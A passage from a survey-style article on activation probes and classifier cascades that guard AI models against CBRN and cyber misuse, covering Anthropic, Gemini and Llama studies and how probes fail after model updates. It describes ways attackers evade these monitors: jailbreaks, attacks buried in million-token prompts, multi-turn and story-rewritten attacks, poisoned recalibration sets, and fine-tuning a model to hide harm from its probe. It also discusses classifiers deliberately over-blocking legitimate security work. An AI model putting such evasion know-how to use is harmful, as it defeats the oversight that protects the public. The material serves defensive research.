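Even a successful jailbreak often makes the model less useful. Two methods that could get past the older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 74% to 32% with one method and 49% with the other. The gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

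### What the cascade owes to training

The cascade catches harmful requests that get past Claude's safety training. In Anthropic's tests of the first-generation classifiers, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded without them and 4.4% succeeded with them. None of these experiments shows how well the classifiers would protect a model that had not been trained to refuse.

The second stage is a language model that Anthropic fine-tuned. The probe also benefited indirectly from fine-tuning, because its training labels in the main experiments came from another fine-tuned classifier. Labels taken directly from the synthetic data worked about as well, though, and the probe needed only about a quarter of the available examples.

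Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give these reasons for using separate detectors instead of training Claude to resist more attacks: further training might damage the model's other abilities, would complicate an already complex process, and would make problems harder to patch later. However, Anthropic has to fit the probe to the activations of each model it guards.

### Probes against cyber misuse

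Anthropic extended the approach to cybersecurity in February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6. Fortune (2026) and SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, report that Anthropic added probes that monitor the model's activations for cyber misuse as it writes. Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to approved partners, also has probes. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the cyber chapter in that model's system card, says they monitor three categories of use.

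NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, says that Claude Opus 5, released in July, uses the same two stages as the CBRN system. A probe screens the activations for all traffic and escalates suspicious conversations to a trained language model. Anthropic states that Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need the help.

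The cyber classifiers block far more legitimate work than the CBRN system does, partly by design. Anthropic divides requests to Fable 5 into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until the company can better identify legitimate users |
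| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though some mistaken blocks will occur |

The mistaken blocks come from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets the classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

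According to the same post, after researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

In August, Anthropic fixed many of the mistakes in Fable 5's biology classifier using the method Sharma and colleagues had described. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's descriptions of this update and the June cyber update do not mention an activation probe.

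Anthropic has also started to relax the guardrail for approved security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers them three levels of access with fewer blocks, on models including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Individuals can apply only for the lowest level, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest. This reduces the blocking of legitimate work without requiring the detector to infer from the text alone who the user is. People who do not apply or do not qualify can still review code and find vulnerabilities in their own source code, but the classifiers may interrupt their other work, such as analysing malware.

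### A brief attempt at steering

Fable 5 also launched with a guardrail that changed the model's activations, which Anthropic intended to avoid helping other companies develop advanced language models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, reports that Anthropic announced it would modify users' queries and steer the model without telling them in a narrow set of cases. After strong criticism, Anthropic replaced the guardrail within 48 hours with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

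Fortune reports that Anthropic apologised and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. With hidden steering, a researcher who received a poor answer could not have known whether the model had failed or the guardrail had interfered, and so would have had no reason to report a false positive.

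## Google DeepMind's misuse probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind also uses activation probes on live traffic to detect prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind these probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with three Gemini models that read the same prompts as text. By the study's own measure, the better probes did slightly worse than the best of those models, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Standard probes missed nearly every attack hidden in a very long prompt, so the better probes needed a new way of combining scores from different tokens.

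### Attackers and defenders ask similar questions

A penetration tester and a criminal may both ask how to exploit the same flaw. Kramár and colleagues call harmless security prompts that resemble attacks "hard negatives". Theirs include requests to check code for vulnerabilities, questions from students on security training sites, and questions about past break-ins such as the 2017 Equifax breach. A student might type one of their example attack prompts, "How do I execute a SQL injection attack", word for word. Attack code also looks much like ordinary code, which people request far more often.

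The probes classify a request from the prompt alone, whereas Anthropic's probe also processes Claude's answer as it is generated. They were trained on little data. An appendix lists 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and only 41 attacks spread over several turns. The researchers deliberately tested the probes on prompts that differed from the training data. For example, they set each probe's threshold using ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, then measured false alarms on coding prompts.

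### Four pooling rules

A probe computes something at every token and has to turn the results into one score for the prompt. The simplest rule takes the mean over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σₜ w · hₜ

The other rules first pass each activation hₜ through a small neural network, which gives a shorter vector yₜ. An attention probe then takes a weighted average of the token scores v · yₜ, like the one that Kantamneni and colleagues tested. The weights are

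aₜ = exp(q · yₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · yₛ)

Here v measures how harmful a token looks and q how much attention it deserves. MultiMax, a rule that Kramár and colleagues introduce, keeps only the highest value:

score = maxₜ (v · yₜ)

Their other new rule, the maximum of rolling means, takes the attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest of those averages:

score = maxₜ [ Σⱼ aⱼ (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ ], with j running from t − 9 to t

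Probes with learned vectors can have several pairs of q and v, called heads, whose scores they add together. The formulas show one head.

Suppose a harmful passage is 200 tokens long, and each of its tokens scores 8 while every other token scores −2. Suppose also that q · y is 5 higher for the harmful tokens, so each one gets exp(5) ≈ 148 times the weight of any other token. The probe flags any prompt that scores above zero.

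| Pooling rule | Prompt of 400 tokens | Prompt of 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention | 7.9 | −1.7 |
| MultiMax | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 8.0 | 8.0 |

In the long prompt, the 999,800 harmless tokens outweigh the harmful passage. With attention, it takes more harmless text to outweigh the passage, but this prompt has enough. Even if each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of a harmless one, the passage gets only 3% of the total weight. The two rules that take a maximum give the same score however much harmless text surrounds the passage.

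### Attacks hidden in a million tokens

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories. To test long prompts, Kramár and colleagues took short harmful requests and put each one before the code, after it or just ahead of the last repository. They built harmless long prompts in a similar way, with an average length of more than 900,000 tokens. Except where the table says otherwise, the probes had trained only on short prompts:

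| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% |
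| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 attacks, in which case the mean linear probe missed 229, the attention probe missed 203, and the maximum of rolling means missed 7. Kramár and colleagues used this last probe in their further experiments and call it the selected probe. They write that the attention probe flags too much on long prompts, but in their table it flagged none of the harmless ones and missed most of the attacks, as expected from the worked example.

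Taking the maximum score creates the opposite risk. If one harmless token in a million gets a misleadingly high score, a 1,000-token prompt has about a 0.1% chance of containing such a token, but a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. This would explain why the MultiMax probes raised so many false alarms on long prompts. Averaging scores over ten tokens before taking the maximum helps remove isolated spikes, as smoothing does in Anthropic's probe.

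Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations for so many tokens do not fit in the training chips' memory. The selected probe got similar results on long prompts without that expense. Its ten-token window suits these tests, though, because each attack was a short request inserted into unrelated code. Kramár and colleagues did not test an attack whose instructions are scattered across many files.

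The results may also understate how well linear probes work. On a set of public classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, the researchers' linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.95 for a standard linear classifier from earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. They also did not test probes that read every layer, as Anthropic's does. On the same public tasks, where the test data resembled the training data, the plain attention probe did as well as any new design. The new pooling rules therefore matter mainly when a deployed probe reads prompts much longer than those it was trained on.

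None of these rules requires the system to reread the prompt whenever a new token arrives. For an attention probe, the update is

A(new) = A(old) + β (v · y − A(old))

where A is the score so far, y comes from the new token, and β is that token's share of all the attention weight to date. The system stores two numbers per head, the score and the total weight. For rolling means, it stores values for the last ten tokens and the highest average so far.

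### Designs found by automated search

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at one close to MultiMax. This final design did about as well overall as the selected probe. But the search used some long prompts to compare designs, so its result on long attacks is a less strict test of generalisation.

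Automated search also exploits scoring errors. When the researchers used AlphaEvolve to write better jailbreaks, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success.

### Multi-turn and rewritten attacks

Long prompts were not the only difficulty. The next table covers the remaining tests and the overall error, which also includes the results on long prompts:

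| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected probe | AlphaEvolve probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Harmless security prompts flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 19.7% | 13.1% | 11.5% | 6.6% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 13.5% | 20.9% | 26.3% | 32.1% |
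| Published jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 20.7% | 33.9% | 42.5% | 27.6% |
| Overall error | 2.04% | 2.21% | 2.64% | 2.53% |

The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that began innocently and became malicious over several turns. The training data had only 41 such conversations, so more examples might help. The probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had embedded each harmful request in a story. A rewrite can accidentally make a request harmless, so a judge model checked that Gemini's response to the rewrite was at least as harmful as the answer a version without safety training gave to the original request.

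The paper calls this last test adaptive red teaming, but each attack in the final version is a single rewrite. The researchers had first given the attacking model ten turns to learn from its failures. This worked no better than making the first attempt again from scratch, for which the chance of at least one success in T tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

where p is the success rate of one try. After AlphaEvolve had improved the attacker's instructions, about 26% of single tries succeeded. For a request with exactly that rate, ten tries would succeed 95% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying is therefore much more dangerous than the miss rate for one prompt suggests, unless the operator also watches for accounts that trigger the detector repeatedly.

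Kramár and colleagues report that their methods do not greatly reduce how often adaptive attacks succeed. They suspect that wrong labels explain some of the misses, but still consider the task far from solved for both probes and language models.

### How the error score protects ordinary users

To set thresholds and rank detectors, Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates on all the test sets into one number. They give false alarms on ordinary traffic 10 times the weight of missed attacks and 25 times the weight of false alarms on hard negatives. Their published formula appears to weight each of the nine test sets separately, but that would give Gemini 2.5 Flash an error of 3.14% instead of the 2.04% in their table. The table fits a version that averages each kind of error first:

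error = (50 × mean FPR on ordinary traffic + 5 × mean FNR + 2 × mean FPR on hard negatives) / 57

This formula is a reconstruction from the published figures. For Flash, the three averages are

mean FPR on ordinary traffic = (0.3 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.50

mean FNR = (8.58 + 6.06 + 13.51 + 8.74 + 20.65) / 5 = 11.51

mean FPR on hard negatives = (14.09 + 19.67) / 2 = 16.88

and the error is

(50 × 0.50 + 5 × 11.51 + 2 × 16.88) / 57 = 2.04

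The same calculation matches the rest of the table to within 0.04 points, which rounding can explain.

A detector that never flagged anything would miss every attack and have an error of 500 / 57 = 8.8%. The linear probe that takes the maximum of a moving average caught at least 85% of the attacks in every test set, but its false alarms on long harmless prompts raised its error to 8.6%, barely better than no detector. A developer who adopts this formula is unlikely to choose a guardrail that interferes with ordinary programming.

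False flags on security professionals' requests count much less toward a detector's error. Wrongly flagging another 25 in every 100 of their requests raises the error as much as wrongly flagging one more in every 100 ordinary prompts. Flash has the lowest error even though it wrongly flagged 14% of harmless security prompts and 20% of harmless security conversations. A company that sells to security teams might prefer the AlphaEvolve probe, which wrongly flagged 5% and 7%. These percentages are rough because they appear to come from test sets of only about 149 prompts and 61 conversations.

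Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With thresholds set that way, the selected probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts and 2% of harmless security prompts, but it missed 70% of the rewritten attacks. The researchers raised the weight to 5 because the detectors missed so many attacks.

### Did a probe beat the language models?

According to the paper's text, the selected probe design with MultiMax pooling at test time outperforms all the language models. But the table gives it an error of 2.50%, which is worse than Flash at 2.04% and Pro at 2.21%. It beats only Flash Lite, at 3.71%. Under the earlier weights, two probes that used rolling means had lower errors than every language model, at 0.87% and 0.88% against 0.94% for Pro. The claim may be left over from an earlier draft. The ranking depends on how heavily a developer weights missed attacks.

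The differences are also small compared with the uncertainty. The test set has 812 long harmless prompts. Judging by the published rates, the selected probe flagged ten of them and Flash flagged six. By the reconstructed formula, the probe's four extra false alarms account for more than a third of the gap between the two detectors' errors.

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. This version's error was 0.8 points lower on average than a typical one's, though the median gain was only 0.3 points. The choice of pooling rule made a much bigger difference. A typical version of the best design had an error of about 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for a typical mean linear probe.

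### A cascade with two thresholds

Probes and language models make different mistakes, so Kramár and colleagues combine them. Their cascade has a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, the system treats the prompt as an attack.
- If the score lies between the two, a language model reads the prompt and decides.

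Anthropic's cascade sends every high-scoring exchange to a second classifier, which can clear it. With two thresholds, the probe's confident errors go uncorrected, so a harmless prompt that scores above τ₂ counts as an attack.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers start by sending every prompt to the language model, then look for prompts the probe could classify instead while adding the fewest errors per call saved. With 1,000 prompts, using the probe for the 20 with the highest scores might remove two errors, because the probe is right where the language model is wrong. Using it for the 600 with the lowest scores might change nothing, while the next 200 might add one missed attack. An operator would make the first two changes, then decide whether saving 200 calls is worth one miss. Choices at the top of the range do not affect those at the bottom, so a program can sort all the possible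 changes by errors added per call saved and consider them in that order.

The setting with the lowest error needs no randomness, but an operator with a fixed budget might want a setting between two of these steps. The operator could get one by using one pair of thresholds for a random share of prompts and another pair for the rest. However, an attacker could then resend a prompt until it got the more lenient pair.

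According to the paper's main figure, the best cascade consulted Flash on about 8% of queries, though parts of an appendix say 3%, and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Consulting Flash more often made the results worse. The paper estimates the cascade's cost at about 2% of the cost of running Flash on every query, which seems too low for 8% of queries unless those queries were shorter than average. Flash was a better second stage than Pro at every budget, even though the cost estimates left out most of Pro's reasoning.

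Kramár and colleagues warn against reading much into the order of these results, since most of the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The intervals also measure different things: a probe's interval shows how much its error might change with another 100 random starting points, while Flash's shows the uncertainty from a limited number of test prompts. The researchers chose the best cascade by comparing many thresholds on the test data, which makes it look slightly better than it would on new data. The evidence that a cascade saves money is much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate than Flash.

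### What Google has said about deployment

The paper states that its findings directly informed Google DeepMind's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. It does not report how often those probes flag real users, what thresholds they use, or what happens to a flagged prompt. Anthropic, by comparison, has published a refusal rate for production traffic.

The test results suggest that the selected probe should not refuse requests by itself. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a false positive rate of 0.7% means about 99% of the probe's flags are mistakes. That rate comes from coding prompts, which resemble attacks more than most traffic does, so the rate across all traffic may be lower. If every flag led to a refusal, Gemini's score on similar coding tasks could fall by at most 0.7 points.

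Google's other statements are more general. Its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, supplemented by safeguards outside the model such as safety filters. These safeguards could include probes. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, which lists version 3.1 of the company's safety framework from April 2026, does not mention probes.

### High-stakes conversations in Llama 3.3 70B

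Outsiders cannot repeat the Gemini experiments, which used a closed model and partly private data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) studied an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and released their code and data. Their probes detect high-stakes conversations, in which a bad answer could do serious harm. This differs from detecting malicious intent, since a patient asking about chest pain is in a high-stakes conversation but has done nothing wrong. The probes are therefore more useful for deciding which conversations need a closer look than for refusing requests.

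McKenzie and colleagues trained the probes on synthetic examples generated by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental health posts and harmful requests in several languages. The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91, similar to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The probes used about a millionth as much computation as those models.

The probes did worse when false positives had to be rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone if false positives directly affected users.

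Their results on pooling differ from those for Gemini. Attention and plain averaging worked well, while the maximum of rolling means did worse. The researchers suggest that the stakes of a conversation depend on its whole context, which a rule that picks out a few tokens would miss. Their texts also had at most about 4,000 tokens, so a harmful passage could not get lost among a million other tokens. The best pooling rule therefore depends on the kind of danger and the length of the text, so a developer would have to test several.

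McKenzie and colleagues also built a cascade, in which a language model checks the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median, and the system averages the two scores. With the same amount of compute, this usually worked better than a language model alone. But half the conversations in their test sets were high-stakes, so the median fell where the probe was least certain. If only one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the median would fall among ordinary conversations, and the language model would check those instead of the ones the probe was least certain about. Kramár and colleagues' two thresholds avoid this because an operator can place them anywhere.

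A few examples from real use improved the probes. According to an online summary by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, adding 32 labelled examples from the target datasets raised the average AUC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 examples, the average exceeded 0.97, which beat all the language models' scores, although the researchers did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra data.

Hand-written test prompts showed that the probe relied on superficial cues in some cases. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Jokes sometimes lowered the score of serious requests, and so did ethical language, as in a prompt that advocated "responsible money laundering". Instructions for harassing people also scored lower when they followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

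## What a probe reads, and whether it survives a model update

A probe's weights and threshold are fitted to the activations of one checkpoint, a saved version of a model's weights. A text classifier can guard a new model unchanged because every model reads and writes text, but activations have no common format. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that ordinary linear probes moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than guessing, even though both models have the same number of layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. Two versions of the same model are much more alike than those two models are, so a probe may keep working after an update, but it can also fail without any visible sign.

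### Quantisation and fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then updated the models and retested the unchanged probes on the same prompts. The probes detected harmful requests, personal data and high-stakes situations, and distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe. In the Gemini tests, the prompts changed and the model stayed the same.

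Some updates were quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Others were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small correction to the weights, or with QLoRA, which does the same on top of a quantised model.

| Update | Median change in AUC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three families of methods) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
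| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Personal-data probes degraded most often. Across all the updates, 57% of them lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% of the probes for harmful requests and 8% of those that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal data. Duan's 2,520 measurements cover only three LoRA corrections and one QLoRA correction per model, so other training data could give quite different percentages.

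Fine-tuning had mostly moved the information that the probes needed, without erasing it. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. An engineer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that turns the new activations back into approximations of the old ones. The old probe then computes

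p = sigmoid(w · Ah + b)

where h is the new model's activation. This repaired all 111 of the stale probes in the test. The criterion was lenient, since recovering half of the lost AUC was enough, but typical results were much better. Probes for harmful requests returned to about 0.955, slightly above their original 0.951.

Duan then tried to predict the losses from facts available before an update, such as the probe's layer and the spread of its scores. For a kind of update missing from the training data, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, against 0.58 for the best simple average of past losses. For an unfamiliar model, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64, so the predictions were only slightly better than the average. The predictions can help an operator choose which probes to test first.

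### The same ranking, a different false positive rate

AUC measures how well a probe ranks prompts, but a guardrail flags prompts that score above a fixed threshold. Suppose a probe's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. If an update then adds 1.3 to every score, a harmless prompt that scored 1.5 now scores 2.8, and the guardrail flags it. The AUC stays the same because the update doesn't change the order of the prompts.

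| | AUC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.983 | 1% | 75% |
| Every score rises by 1.3 | 0.983 | 15% | 98% |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that updating a public model can make a frozen probe flag more harmless prompts or miss more harmful ones. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model. Moving from the base version of Mistral 7B to its chat version raised the false positive rate from 1.0% to 15.1%, while AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Between two chat versions of Mistral 7B, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%, while AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.973. Duan's criteria for a stale probe, which use AUC alone, would not have detected either failure.

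The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the first set, but nearly all of those involved replacing a base model with its chat version, which few operators would do with a working guardrail in place. The second set consists mostly of updates to models that already follow instructions. In that set, the rate at least doubled in two of nine comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In the four comparisons between later stages of post-training, it changed by no more than about a quarter.

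Safety training may disrupt a probe more than other fine-tuning does. After 25 steps of LoRA training on a Mistral model, the probe's false positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target when the training data was general instructions, and 21 times when it was a safety dataset. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The two studies differ on how much LoRA harms ranking. Shire and Kim found a median AUC loss of about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's, and could not explain the difference. It may matter that they averaged activations over the prompt and used the best layer, whereas Duan read only the last token and counted all six layers.

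### What recalibration needs

To reset the threshold, an operator runs the updated model on a stored set of harmless prompts that resemble live traffic, then sets the threshold to the score that 1% of the prompts reach. The operator therefore needs the prompts themselves, not just their old scores. With 1,000 stored prompts and no new labels, Shire and Kim brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons of the first set.

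Counting how many stored prompts score above the old threshold also shows whether the threshold needs resetting. This count detected 94% of the cases in which an update had doubled or halved the false positive rate at some layer, while a check based on Duan's AUC criteria detected 2%.

Recalibrating the threshold does not restore detection. With the threshold reset for Mistral's chat version, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. Realigning the activations with a matrix does not remove the need to recalibrate. With one way of fitting the matrix, the false positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 comparisons, and with another in 13 of the 27.

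The stored prompts must also be protected from tampering. If an attacker adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000, those ten use up the 1% allowance, and the new threshold ends up above the score of every harmless prompt. When Shire and Kim tried this, the recalibrated probes caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. Recalibrating on unlabelled live traffic instead is risky, because a rise in attacks raises the threshold just when the operator needs it low.

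Testing with harmless prompts cannot catch every failure. Shire and Kim deliberately fine-tuned a model to hide one category of harm from its probe. For one of the three categories they tried, three of five attempts succeeded without setting off either check. Testing with a small set of labelled harmful prompts from each category caught these failures, but the attack had not been designed to evade that test.

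### Carrying a probe to another model

Bakker and Louizos avoid raw activations by describing each input through its angles to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors:

r(x) = [angle(x, a₁), angle(x, a₂), …, angle(x, aₖ)]

If one anchor prompt asks for a bomb recipe and another for a cake recipe, a question about poisons might lie 40 degrees from the first and 75 from the second. Two models can use entirely different coordinates and still give similar angles. To avoid matching layers between models, Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one vector before measuring the angles. A new model has to process the anchors once, and nobody has to label anything.

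They trained probes to predict whether Llama Guard 3, a text classifier, would call a model's answer unsafe. They used 600 anchors and two sets of prompts, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. The table gives the AUC:

| Probe | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, trained on the guarded model | 0.965 | 0.886 |
| Anchor probe, trained on the guarded model | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Anchor probe from another model in the study's main group | 0.864 | 0.836 |
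| The same, moved to OLMo 3 7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| The same, moved to Gemma 3 12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| The same, moved to GPT-OSS 20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

The last three models come from families outside the main group. Their BeaverTails scores are rough because at most 5% of their answers were unsafe. Even so, a probe with an AUC of 0.67 on GPT-OSS is of little use as a guardrail, and Bakker and Louizos report larger losses when they hold the false positive rate at 10%. Anchor probes look more useful for updates to a single model, since they lost less accuracy than ordinary probes after LoRA and QLoRA training, though they would still need a new threshold.

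### Detectors that ignore the rule

A probe that survives an update may still not detect what its name suggests. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, 2026) tested detectors that judge whether a described situation breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. Their own probe uses the difference between average activations for compliant and non-compliant cases. With Llama 3.2 1B, its AUC averaged 0.952 across 20 areas of regulation.

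Deleting the rule from the input, or replacing it with one from a different area, left the probe's AUC at 0.955. Deleting the situation lowered it to 0.563. The probe had evidently learned to recognise situations that sound like violations. A direction fitted to separate positive film reviews from negative ones scored 0.914 on the same cases, so negative tone may account for much of the signal.

The test data allowed this, because most situations sounded either compliant or not, whatever the rule. Sadhu and colleagues therefore built 200 sets of four cases in which neither the rule nor the situation gives away the answer. A set might look like this:

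| | Data kept for 400 days | Data kept for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: keep for at most 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule: keep for at least 90 days | Compliant | Violation |

Nearly every fast detector did about as well as guessing:

| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 |
| The original probe, on three models | 0.50–0.54 |
| Best probe retrained on these cases | 0.670 |
| Latent Policy Guard, a classifier that receives the rule | 0.535 |
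| Language model answering in one token | 0.507 |
| The same language model reasoning step by step | 0.849 |

The last result comes from only 40 of the 200 sets. In another test, Latent Policy Guard identified the relevant rule over 90% of the time, but it changed its verdict in 7% of cases when the researchers replaced that rule with one that permitted the behaviour.

Text classifiers failed too, so these results count against any detector that has to combine a rule with a situation in a single pass, whether it reads text or internal activations. Anthropic's probe for weapons requests avoids the problem because its policy is fixed in its training labels. GAVEL avoids part of it by combining its concepts in code outside the model. A company whose rules change often would need a slower second stage that reasons about the rule.

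Sadhu and colleagues also compared their probe with a word-count baseline on 11 datasets, leaving each one out of training in turn. Both had an average AUC of 0.728. The probe did much better on regulatory cases and worse on some others, so reading activations gave no overall advantage.

### What the original computation adds

Activations cannot contain information that is missing from the full text. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) points out that a model computes its activations from its input by a fixed procedure, so anyone with the same input and weights could recompute them. Activations can only make information easier to extract, or extractable with less computation. That leaves open how much a monitor gains by reading activations from the original run instead of having the model reread the transcript.

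*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly. Each model answered every question twice, once with a hint from the user about the answer and once without. When the model gave the hinted answer, the monitor had to tell whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The monitor was a small LoRA correction that was switched on only after the conversation ended, so it could use the model's stored state without changing the answer.

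The researchers trained one monitor on the original runs and others on the same model's state after it had reread a modified transcript. The table gives each monitor's AUC:

| What the monitor read | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same conversation after an added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same text, quoted inside one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
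| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Reading the original run improved on the best alternative by at most 0.014, and for Gemma 4 12B the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The original run often helped more on questions where rewording changed whether the hint affected the model. Oldfield and colleagues found a similarly modest advantage when the influence came from an instruction planted in a tool's output. The models always chose between two options and wrote no reasoning, so the results may not extend to deception over a long task.

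This weakens the claim that internal activations offer a unique view of what a model is doing, at least for these behaviours. Probes still need less compute than rereading a transcript, which takes another full pass through the model.

The result might also let an operator keep using the same probe after a model update, by keeping the old checkpoint and having it read the new model's conversations. The probe would not become outdated, but every conversation would need a second pass through the old checkpoint. Oldfield and colleagues tested only rereading by the same model, so this remains to be tried.

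### From a good score to a usable alarm

For agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, a probe can have a high AUC and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose 8% of harmless tasks score above every harmful task, and the other 92% score below every harmful task. The AUC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless tasks flags no harmful ones.

Gao tested a probe on AgentDojo, in which an agent reads tool results that contain planted instructions. The probe, on Qwen2.5 7B, predicted whether the agent would obey them with an AUC of 0.922. But at a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 5% of tasks, it detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed at least once. Two other monitors had false alarm rates of 19% and 20% at thresholds meant to allow 10%.

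The test was strict because each task had ten attempts, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the whole task. Even a low false-alarm rate per attempt could therefore affect many tasks, so Gao set the threshold using the highest score among each task's safe attempts. The study also had fewer harmful tasks than the minimum of 40 set in advance. On two easier tests without agents, the best monitors had AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935 and caught 64% and 72% of positive cases at the 5% setting.

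Setting a threshold with statistical confidence also takes more data than many agent tests provide. If an operator places the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless tasks, the chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds α is at most

(1 − α)ᵐ

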